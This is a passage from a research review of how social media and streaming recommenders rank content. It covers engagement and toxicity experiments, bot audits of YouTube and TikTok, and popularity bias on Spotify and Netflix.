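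Moehring also estimated how much engagement would fall if the ranking favoured credible publishers. The adjusted ranking multiplies the predicted chance of a comment by 1 − λ if the publisher has a low rating and leaves it unchanged otherwise. At λ = 0 this is ordinary engagement ranking, and at λ = 1 posts from publishers with low ratings score zero. Setting λ to 1 reduces engagement by 5.0% compared with the personalised engagement ranking. An intermediate value raises the credible share by 6.8 percentage points and reduces engagement by 2.0%.

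These results come from a model, not a live test, and are based on unusually active users who had each commented on at least 25 articles. The simulation also started from posts that had already reached Reddit's top 25. A ranking of everything people submitted might have promoted much worse posts that were just as engaging.

### Do toxic posts hold people's attention?

Engagement ranking should favour toxic posts only if they increase engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether they do with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of these users. It hid any text that a classifier predicted more than 30% of people would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive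 someone out of a discussion. This removed 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

The group's time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and they saw 27% fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by a small but measurable 0.054 standard deviations. People shifted some of their time to other sites, including Reddit, where they spent 1.8 more minutes a day. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote. Facebook's and Twitter's advertising income therefore depended partly on material that many users would call unpleasant.

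In the two-selves model, shorter sessions may leave people better off. To test whether they did here, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment with 4,120 people. Those shown more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers then asked participants how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a comparable neutral one. The amount they wanted for a post full of swearing did not differ significantly from the amount for a cleaner version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining.

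A later experiment gives more reason not to treat toxicity as a simple measure of harm to the reader. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and hid toxic posts from some of them. In that group, symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations, and the proportion with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a random selection of other posts had no such effect.

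The group also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from large accounts. A friend's rude comment also shows what one's friends are arguing about, and the extension removed that information along with the rudeness. The researchers do not conclude that moderation is a mistake, since toxic posts can also hurt people other than the reader. They suggest labelling toxic posts so users can decide whether to look, and moderating friends' posts more lightly than influencers' posts.

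### What platforms lose by ranking differently

Companies care more about whether users keep coming back than about any single click. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have kept some users on largely chronological feeds for long periods, and these users spend substantially less time there and are less likely to return. In a 2018 test at Facebook, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In experiments in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-term chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also found that switching people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm increased their engagement.

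These experiments do not isolate the effect of predicting engagement, because the ordinary rankings also depend on many other factors. In an article for Lawfare, people who have worked in and studied the industry argue that companies use a complex mix of signals and cannot focus only on engagement. The ranking at a large platform may include hundreds of extra terms, many of which push down spam, clickbait or misinformation.

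Experiments in 2020 gave chronological feeds to samples drawn from about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). These people saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues put the increase in untrustworthy content at 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The chronological feeds had lost Facebook's quality controls as well as its predictions of engagement, which helps to explain the increase, so it would be wrong to conclude that engagement ranking makes a feed more credible.

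Companies' own data provide more direct evidence. A Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by the company's own scoring system. Participants at the workshop had seen similar patterns, which were stronger for political and health content and for heavily reshared posts. When Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links in 2021 and 2022, 60% to 80% of the posts failed at least one basic check, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was copied. These findings give good support to the charge about low-quality content, if quality means originality and an identifiable source.

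### When short-term losses become gains

In a Facebook experiment, demoting low-quality posts reduced engagement at first but not in the long run. The company removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, and the largest changes involved clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements. After one month these users were more active than other users and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

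YouTube saw the same reversal more quickly when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Companies typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A team that judged either change by engagement over that period would probably have made the wrong decision, even on purely commercial grounds.

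Some of the content that critics dislike keeps people using a platform. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait, scams and misleading headlines, from sensitive content, such as nudity, swearing, hate speech and partisan argument. On this account, low-quality content gets clicks but repels users over time, so the engagement a platform loses by demoting it is mostly temporary, and retention can increase. Sensitive content tends to keep users, so demoting it causes a lasting loss of engagement. Many users also express fairly positive attitudes towards sensitive content when surveyed.

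The evidence on clickbait is stronger than the evidence on sensitive content because it includes a two-year experiment. The toxic-post experiment is consistent with Cunningham on sensitive content, but it lasted only six weeks, and YouTube's loss may still have been shrinking at about that point. Brady's participants enjoyed Bluesky more when extreme accounts had less influence, which suggests that the trade-off may be milder than Cunningham implies.

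A longer experiment had mixed results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared five alternatives with the platforms' own rankings. Two promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, and a fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

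Averaged over the five alternative rankings, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The drop on Facebook would be expected if the company's ranking was already close to the maximum for time spent. X's ranking clearly was not, and its owners could have made the feed less divisive while also increasing time spent, except with the ranking based on approval from both parties, which reduced time on X.

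Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The added news and the posts that defied stereotypes accounted for most of the decline, while the ranking that demoted insults had no significant effect. Replacing what people chose to follow with something more edifying appears to make their experience slightly worse. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and it could not show how authors would respond if a platform changed the ranking for everyone.

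### Shallow and deep engagement

A company can also keep ranking by engagement but be more selective about which kinds it counts. Participants at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues generally agreed that actions that take more time, effort or intent matter more for retention. Bookmarking a post or writing a long comment is a better sign than a quick like. YouTube's change from ranking by clicks to ranking by both clicks and watch time fits this view, because retention later rose even though clicks fell in the short term.

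In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues looked for behaviour that predicted which infrequent users of Pinterest, where people browse and save images, would become more active. They started with users who had been active on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of these users were active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks.

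At first, people who clicked more or had brief contact with more topics seemed more likely to come back. These counts were misleading because somebody who scrolls past more images has more chances to click. When the researchers divided each count by the number of images shown and compared it with the person's usual rate, both became signs that the person was less likely to come back. Saving images, following a trail of related ones and exploring several topics in depth remained signs that the person was more likely to return.

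Pinterest then added predictions of later actions, such as downloads and screenshots, to its ranking. In a live test, sessions that included at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36%, and the number of weekly users rose by about 0.1%. The company also tried penalizing images that people open and leave almost at once, at first counting any view shorter than one second. Overall figures on the home feed improved, but retention fell among less regular users. Engineers shortened the limit to half a second for these users and kept it at one second for regular users. In a month-long test of the new version, sessions with a meaningful action rose by 0.16% and total time by 0.35%.

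The gains are small, but they show that a ranking can discount shallow engagement without reducing the total time people spend. They are weaker evidence that such a ranking serves people better. Wang and colleagues treat longer sessions and quicker returns as good outcomes, but both can also result from the habits and self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues measured, so frequent returns can include visits that people would have preferred not to make.

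## Does YouTube or TikTok steer viewers towards worse videos?

In a 2012 post, YouTube explained to the people who make its videos why it had started ranking them by how long people watched instead of how many clicked. It wrote that more viewing was a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found. The company has revised its target several times since, and one of its senior engineers now denies that the site is designed to maximise viewing time. Outsiders cannot inspect the ranking, so researchers have created more than 100,000 automated accounts, had them watch videos and recorded what came up next.

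### From clicks to watch time to surveys

When YouTube began building a recommendation system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed everybody the same "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, according to a history YouTube published in 2021. Engineers later trained the system to get clicks, and it got them even when the videos weren't what viewers wanted. Somebody searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and keep trying other videos, and the system would count every click as a success.

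In March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that daily views immediately fell by about 20%, but just as many people visited the site and total watch time rose. YouTube told video makers that it now favoured videos that led to longer sessions on the site, so trimming or padding a video would not necessarily help.

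Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for the change in both the research literature and YouTube's statements. One is that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while watch time was a better sign that a video matched them. The other is that longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements. The explanations are compatible, and the 2012 post included both, promising video makers more engaged audiences and more revenue.

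The fall in views supports the first explanation. If people clicked a fifth less but still visited as often, many of the lost clicks were probably on videos they had not wanted. Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, recalled a phone call from a man who had quit his job to make such videos and feared he could no longer pay his mortgage. The rise in watch time is weaker evidence, since it could also mean that the videos had become harder to stop watching.

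In the autumn of 2012 YouTube's executives set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. According to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, they told employees that this goal mattered more than revenue. Money may still have been important, since more viewing gives a site more advertising to sell. Concern for viewers and concern for revenue would have favoured the same choice in most decisions, but they conflict over videos that people keep watching and later regret.

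YouTube responded to that problem by asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. A model predicts the missing ratings, and engineers check its predictions against real ratings that were kept out of its training. In the earlier example, stretching out the prank video raised its expected watch time to 0.80 minutes per showing, just ahead of the documentary's 0.75. If half of the prank's viewing time and 80% of the documentary's would earn four or five stars, the valued watch time is 0.40 minutes for the prank and 0.60 for the documentary, so the documentary ranks first again.

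However, viewers can be satisfied with a bad video. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, point out that loyal fans tend to report high satisfaction. They cite Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose latest videos had more than 30 likes for every dislike. At the time, YouTube had a new internal measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it worked. For news and information, the company also came to rely on human evaluators, because people may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

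On its help page, YouTube now says it aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Todd Beaupré, a senior director, said in a September 2026 interview on one of YouTube's own channels that no single metric is a good indicator of value. He gave the example of somebody who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. The weight given to each metric also varies between people and devices, so time may count for more on a television and a like for more on a phone. PPC Land's report notes that the interview included no supporting data. Goodrow made a similar case under oath earlier that year, when a lawyer in a trial over social media addiction questioned him about the billion-hour goal. He replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time", according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026).

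### Why viewing records and fresh accounts are not enough

Outside researchers can check such statements by studying what a panel of real people watched, or by creating accounts and following the recommendations to see where they lead. Neither method separates the algorithm's effect from the user's choice.

Suppose we score videos from 0 (no partisan content) to 1 (extremely partisan), and the average on the site is 0.1. A keen partisan watches videos that average 0.6. A panel study would record the 0.6 but not whether this person searched for the videos or accepted what the site offered. An account with the same history that only follows recommendations gets videos that average 0.4. Researchers auditing the site with that account might conclude that the algorithm pushes people towards partisan content, because 0.4 is four times the site's average, even though this viewer's own choices were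 more partisan than the recommendations. A new account is even less informative about this person, because the system has no history to use in personalising its recommendations.

To estimate the algorithm's effect, researchers need both numbers for the same viewer. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues designed an experiment to get them, published in 2024 as *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

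### Bots that copy a viewer, then stop

The researchers started from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. From 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they drew 24,871 viewing histories, each 120 videos long. About 66% of the histories consisted almost entirely of centrist material, and only 1.1% were mainly far-right. They chose 125 histories for the main experiment, 93 from the far-right group and 32 from the centre, deliberately including many of the rare far-right ones.

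For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each. The first bot then kept copying the real person for another 60 videos. The second always played the top video in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts.

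On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. In a regression that controlled for what the bots had watched in the first phase, the gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos, or about three-fifths to a fifth of the partisan scores' standard deviation of 0.08. The bots' viewing also did not become more extreme relative to the person's over time. Results were similar for far-left histories.

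Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at people who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession. Earlier research had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing afterwards, possibly because YouTube overreacts to them. But after bursts of two to four videos, the gap between the person and the recommendation-only bots generally widened, because people kept watching far-right videos without much encouragement from the recommendations.

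A second experiment tested how long recommendations keep reflecting what a viewer used to watch. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history, then switched to a centrist one. Within roughly 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's, however long the far-right history had been. The homepage recommendations also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small proportion of far-right videos still appeared after 90, and they took longer to fade when the far-right history was longer.

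The findings apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce recommendations of borderline material. The panel excluded phones. The bots replayed months of viewing in two or three days, playing each video for half as long as the real person had watched it. The scores apply to whole channels, so a mild video from a far-right channel counts as far-right.

A more basic limit is that the real people had recommendations too. Suppose a sidebar has 30 videos, two of them far-right, and a viewer clicks on those two. A bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video once in 15 tries on average, and the difference is treated as a result of the viewer's preferences. That is reasonable, but the viewer might never have found either video without the sidebar. The experiment compares passive viewing with the way people use YouTube, so it cannot show what they would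 watch if YouTube had no recommendations.

### An audit that seems to disagree

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger audit that is often cited on the other side. It used 100,000 "sock puppets", automated accounts that pose as users. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions. The researchers recorded the account's homepage, then had it follow the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos.

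The researchers estimated a video's slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter. If those people followed R well-known conservative accounts and L well-known liberal ones, the slant is (R − L)/(R + L), from −1 for very left to +1 for very right. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58.0% of the very-left ones. Further along the trail of recommendations, very-right accounts got 37% more very-right recommendations than at the start, but there was no lasting increase for very-left accounts.

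The videos hardly became more extreme. Over the trail, the average slant of the matching videos went from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones. But the share of recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Some 36% of the accounts came across at least one video from these channels, close to the roughly 33% that a steady 2% chance at each of 20 steps would produce. The list is broad, and includes categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well as for QAnon.

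Both sets of results can be true because the researchers used different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared accounts with one another and with the start of the trail, and found that recommendations lean the way the user leans. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that recommendations lean less far than what the user went on to watch. The figures from Haroon and colleagues' audit fit this explanation. The very-right accounts had watched only very-right videos, and the first video on their homepage was very right 65.5% of the time, which is highly partisan but more mixed than their watch history.

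The sock puppets also behaved differently, watching only politics before the test and then accepting every recommendation, which few people do. Iyer (2023) reports in *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* that Manoel Ribeiro, who worked on the counterfactual bots, praised the scale of the audit but warned that it used no real viewing histories and that real users do not follow recommendations blindly. The growth in problematic channels still counts against YouTube, particularly for people who leave autoplay on.

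Audits disagree about which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues concluded that it leans right, partly because accounts with a balanced history got mostly right-leaning recommendations. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, a study that used 360 bots in six political groups, reached the opposite conclusion.

### TikTok and YouTube Shorts

One might expect TikTok to steer people more than YouTube, because its For You feed plays one recommended video after another and gives viewers less choice. In the largest recent audit, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 runs with new accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia during the presidential campaign. On each partisan account, they spent a day playing up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then six days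 on the For You feed. Over 27 weeks, the accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content matching their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. The difference was much larger than the researchers' models predicted from likes, comments, views and follower counts. The researchers could not determine whether it came from the ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else. They could classify only the 23% of videos with English transcripts.

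The timing within each run is at least as informative about whether feeds draw people ever deeper into a topic. Political videos became much more common after the first day of partisan viewing, then less common as the account watched more of the feed, though they always remained more common than on accounts with no political history.

A later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found a similar drift away from some contentious subjects. It ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Each simulated a user who was interested in the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or American politics and held a position on it. A language model judged from each video's description and transcript whether it suited that user. The account watched suitable videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and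 skipped the rest. The feed showed the accounts more than 80,000 different videos over nine to 15 days.

The researchers used cooking as a neutral comparison. TikTok personalised the feed much more strongly for cooking than for the contentious topics, except American politics, and it moved accounts away from subjects associated with misinformation. When accounts showed an interest in American politics, TikTok reinforced it, and the feed drifted towards videos critical of the right, whereas the 2024 audit had found a skew in the other direction.

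Such reversals may reflect changes in the news, in what people post or in the algorithm. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits three years later. The work took about nine months and found that the situation had changed significantly. Some of the bots' deliberate actions may also have had no effect. For example, following an account did not seem to work on TikTok's website, even for real users. Many audits use the website because it is easier to automate, although most people use the app.

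How much of the feed responds to a user's behaviour is also uncertain. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real TikTok data that found 30% to 50% of videos were personalised, with likes and follows having the largest effect. Users who want less of something often complain that the "Not Interested" button does little, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026). The same paper cautions that the button might have an effect that an audit can detect and still give users far less control than they expect.

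There is less evidence on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Pecher and colleagues describe a large study that started from videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, and found that recommendations quickly moved to entertainment and other non-political subjects. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, compared the images in successive recommendations by generating captions for still frames. They also found that topics drift, and that the pattern differs between politically sensitive subjects and general ones.

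### What about quality?

Most of this research measures videos' politics rather than their quality, though a very partisan video can be calm and well researched, and an apolitical one can be worthless. The political results may even be misleading about quality. When a feed moves people from a contentious subject to entertainment, researchers worried about extremism regard it as good news, but someone who fears a lowest common denominator could see it as the problem. In the TikTok audit, half of the accounts interested in vaccines were in favour of them, so a feed that plays down the whole subject may hide good information along with bad.

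Misinformation is the aspect of quality with the most evidence. In 2019 YouTube began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, using a model trained on evaluators' judgements of whether videos were inaccurate, deceptive or harmful. The company reports a 70% fall in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. If the demotion caused the whole fall, the previous ranking had produced more than three times as much of this viewing as the new one.

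YouTube says that borderline videos are not especially engaging. It points out that videos claiming the Earth is flat outnumber those saying it is round but get far fewer views on average. Even with low average views, a personalised system could still find the few people who will watch flat-earth videos for hours.

The best evidence on clickbait is still YouTube's own experience. Switching from clicks to watch time in 2012 cut views without driving visitors away, and demoting tabloid-style videos eventually raised watch time. Both results suggest that ranking by clicks had favoured worse videos, if "worse" means that people abandoned them or that YouTube's staff judged them trashy. They also show that changing what the algorithm ranks by can partly correct the problem.

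None of the audits described here scored videos for educational value, accuracy across ordinary subjects or suitability for children. Some used non-political interests. For example, *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used bots that liked gaming, food or both and watched about 500 videos a day. But a video's topic doesn't show its quality, since a cooking video could be an excellent lesson or a recipe that doesn't work. YouTube has described measures for children, including timers, prompts to take breaks and keeping videos that show minors in risky situations out of recommendations. These measures address safety and viewing time, but reveal little about the quality of the remaining videos.

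The counterfactual bots could help fill this gap. Hosseinmardi and colleagues rescored the videos their bots had watched by popularity, using views, likes and comments, and found that following recommendations did not consistently lead to more or less popular videos. Researchers could score the same videos using teachers' ratings of educational value, or viewers' own ratings a week later. If the bots that followed recommendations ended up with lower-rated videos than the people they had copied, that would be direct evidence that YouTube steers viewers towards worse videos.

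## Do recommendations push listeners and viewers towards the same hits?

Recommenders favour popular titles because they have more data about them, and this popularity bias can reinforce itself. Recommending a popular film brings it more viewers, whose viewing adds data that leads to more recommendations. A film with only fifty viewers may never gain many more, even among people who would love it.

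If this loop is strong, personalised feeds could bring back the mass audiences of broadcast television. Researchers have modelled the loop since the 2000s, and Spotify and Netflix have run experiments large enough to measure its effect in practice.

### How a small lead grows

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, reduce the loop to a shop with two products, white and black. Customers arrive one at a time, and each would buy white with probability p if left alone. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and each customer follows the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore:

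p(1 − r) + r, if white is ahead

p(1 − r), if black is ahead

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. Without recommendations, white would end up with 70% of sales. With them, white's chance of each sale is 0.85 while it leads and 0.35 while it trails. In the long run, white ends up with 85% of sales about 73% of the time. The rest of the time, black takes an early lead by chance, recommendations help it stay ahead, and it ends up with 65% of sales, although customers would choose it only 30% of the time without recommendations.

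Luck matters less when tastes are stronger and recommendations weaker. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.25, white always ends up ahead, but its share still grows from 90% to 92.5%. Fleder and Hosanagar show that recommendations increase concentration on average for almost every combination of p and r.

The model implies that popularity should become more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had already found both effects among real listeners. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded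 each song. Every world started with no downloads.

In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than they were among people who chose without seeing the download counts. The hits also differed from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who chose independently. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. In a second experiment, songs were listed in order of downloads instead of arranged at random, and success became even more unequal and even less predictable.

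A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the songs' popularity rankings, so that the least popular songs appeared to be hits, and showed the false rankings to some of the 12,207 participants. Over time, most songs moved towards their false rank, but the inverted ranking as a whole did not become real.

Nobody in these experiments got a personal recommendation. Everyone in a given world saw the same counts, so the results apply most directly to charts and other lists that look the same to every visitor. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, points out that the loop can also do good by bringing a very good item to more people.

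### Wider for each person, narrower for everyone

People often credit recommendations with introducing them to things they would never have found, and they can all be right even if the audience as a whole is converging on the same items. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, give an example with four users who each consume a different item: A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Individual diversity doubles because each user now consumes two items instead of one, but aggregate diversity halves because nobody consumes C or D any more.

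Fleder and Hosanagar found a milder version of this in a simulation of 50 shoppers and 50 products. Each shopper preferred products close to their tastes but knew of only some of the 50, mainly the mainstream ones. A recommendation made the shopper aware of a product and more likely to buy it. To measure concentration, they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products take nearly all the sales.

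| | Gini coefficient | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Recommend what similar shoppers bought most | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| The same, but marking down products popular with everyone | 0.74 | 1.83 |

With the simpler recommender, shoppers bought a narrower range of products, both individually and as a group. The version that gave popular products less weight widened each person's range, but on average overall sales still became slightly more concentrated, because the products that were new to one shopper were often ones that other people had already bought. Concentration fell in 17% of the runs with this version.

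A list of the five best-selling products concentrated sales more than either recommender, with a Gini coefficient of 0.85. Replacing a best-seller list with a recommender would therefore spread a shop's sales across more products, while adding a recommender to a shop that had no list would concentrate them. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion, as it can in studies of amplification.

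### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues studied a change of this kind on Spotify in spring 2019. The experiment included 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, they all saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For about half, chosen at random, a neural network picked the ten based on the music each person had listened to. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country.

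Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%, but from a low base: about eight streams per 100 users rose to about ten. All of the gain came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

Listening became less concentrated across the whole group. Among the 1,000 most popular podcasts, the Gini coefficient for streams fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Listeners also differed more from one another in their choices among Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime. A measure of these differences rose by 5.96%.

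Individual listening became narrower on average. Holtz and colleagues measured its variety with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of someone's streams are in one category and highest if they are spread evenly over all 13. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. Some of this difference may have arisen because personalisation attracted extra listeners whose interests were already narrower. They therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and found a similar fall of 11.29%. This estimate relies on age, gender and length of membership to identify those people.

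Part of the narrowing may also be an artefact of how podcasts are tagged. A single podcast tagged as comedy, educational, family and stories counts as varied listening, so entropy would fall if people switched to podcasts with fewer tags, even if their interests stayed the same. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the two weeks ended, and some disappeared.

The comparison group saw a list of hits, so the experiment could not show what people would have played with no shelf at all. This may help explain why Lee and Hosanagar found the opposite in an earlier field experiment. Holtz and colleagues write that introducing a recommender in that experiment maintained or increased individual diversity but reduced aggregate diversity. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the algorithms, settings and measures of diversity.

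### Narrow listening and leaving Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, looked for the same narrowing in music. They analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. They used 850 million playlists to place every song on a kind of map, where songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together, then scored each person's listening by how widely it was scattered. This method treats a funk song and a Gregorian chant as more varied than two Beatles songs, whereas counting titles would treat both pairs as equally varied.

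On Spotify, music that people chose themselves, through searches or their own collections, was almost always more varied than music from personalised playlists, radio stations and editors' playlists. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 tended to rely less on these programmed sources and more on their own choices.

Subscribers with broad tastes were also much more likely to stay with Spotify. Among the least active subscribers, the share who left within a year was 30 percentage points above Spotify's average for those with the narrowest tastes and five points above it for those with the broadest. Among very active subscribers, it was three points above average for those with the narrowest tastes and seven points below for those with the broadest. Users of the free version with broad tastes were up to 35 percentage points more likely to become paying subscribers than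 equally active users with narrow tastes.

None of this shows that recommendations narrow people's listening or that narrow listening makes them leave. Anderson and colleagues themselves note that someone might put on a personalised playlist when they want more of the same and search when they want a change, and that varied listening and a long subscription could both be signs of a keen music lover.

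They also ran a randomised test, but it addressed a different question. For one week, 540,000 users of the free version who opened playlists for particular decades got songs ranked in one of three ways: by overall popularity, by similarity to their usual music, or by a model's predictions of which songs they would finish. Ranking by similarity instead of popularity increased streams by 25.66% among people with narrow tastes and 10.03% among those with broad tastes. Skips also rose, by 2.89% and 4.71% respectively.

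So personalisation was most effective for people whose listening was already narrow. The researchers did not test whether it made anyone's listening narrower, and a one-week test would show little about who leaves Spotify within a year. The podcast experiment is better evidence that recommendations can narrow what people listen to. If narrow listening does make people leave, Spotify has a commercial reason to recommend a wider range, even if it loses some streams this week.

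### Newer evidence from music

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that 1% of artists receive 90% of streams. Recommendations from a model associated with the music service Deezer had a Gini coefficient of 0.87. Songs that were common in its training data got a disproportionate share of recommendations, while many rare songs got none. Radio is also highly concentrated, with the top 1% of songs receiving 99.99% of plays of new releases, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the one for streaming because it counts songs rather than artists.

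Two recent papers simulate the long-run effects of the recommendation feedback loop. *Stay or Stray* (2026) fits a mathematical model to about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform and finds that popularity bias emerges over 100,000 simulated steps. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), individual diversity falls over time with every recommender and dataset tested, as long as people keep following recommendations at the same rate.

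Real listeners may be less passive than simulated ones. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) cites research showing that people like a piece of music more as they get to know it, then start to tire of it. It also finds, in Deezer's data, that users who keep exploring unfamiliar music move on to less popular tracks. Simulations that leave out boredom will probably exaggerate how far the feedback loop can push people towards hits.

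Coavoux and Aussant (2025) used a French survey from 2018 to match people who used streaming platforms with similar people who did not. The users had more diverse tastes in music, films and especially television series. This is weak evidence about the effects of ranking, because a streaming subscription also gives people access to a huge catalogue. *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, reports that algorithms appeared to make listeners more alike and to favour promoted artists, but that people listened to more music overall and aggregate diversity hardly changed.

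The bias is probably most serious for newcomers, who start with no data. The University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* reports on an analysis of more than two million tracks for a state music agency. The researchers found no evidence that Spotify's algorithms were killing Australian music, but found that the algorithms helped keep conditions difficult for less-established artists.

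Better technology may not reduce the concentration on hits. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), a study of YouTube Music, cites earlier findings that ranking models aimed at satisfaction lean further towards popular and familiar music as they become more complex. If that were true in general, concentration would get worse as recommenders improved.

### What happened when Netflix improved its recommender

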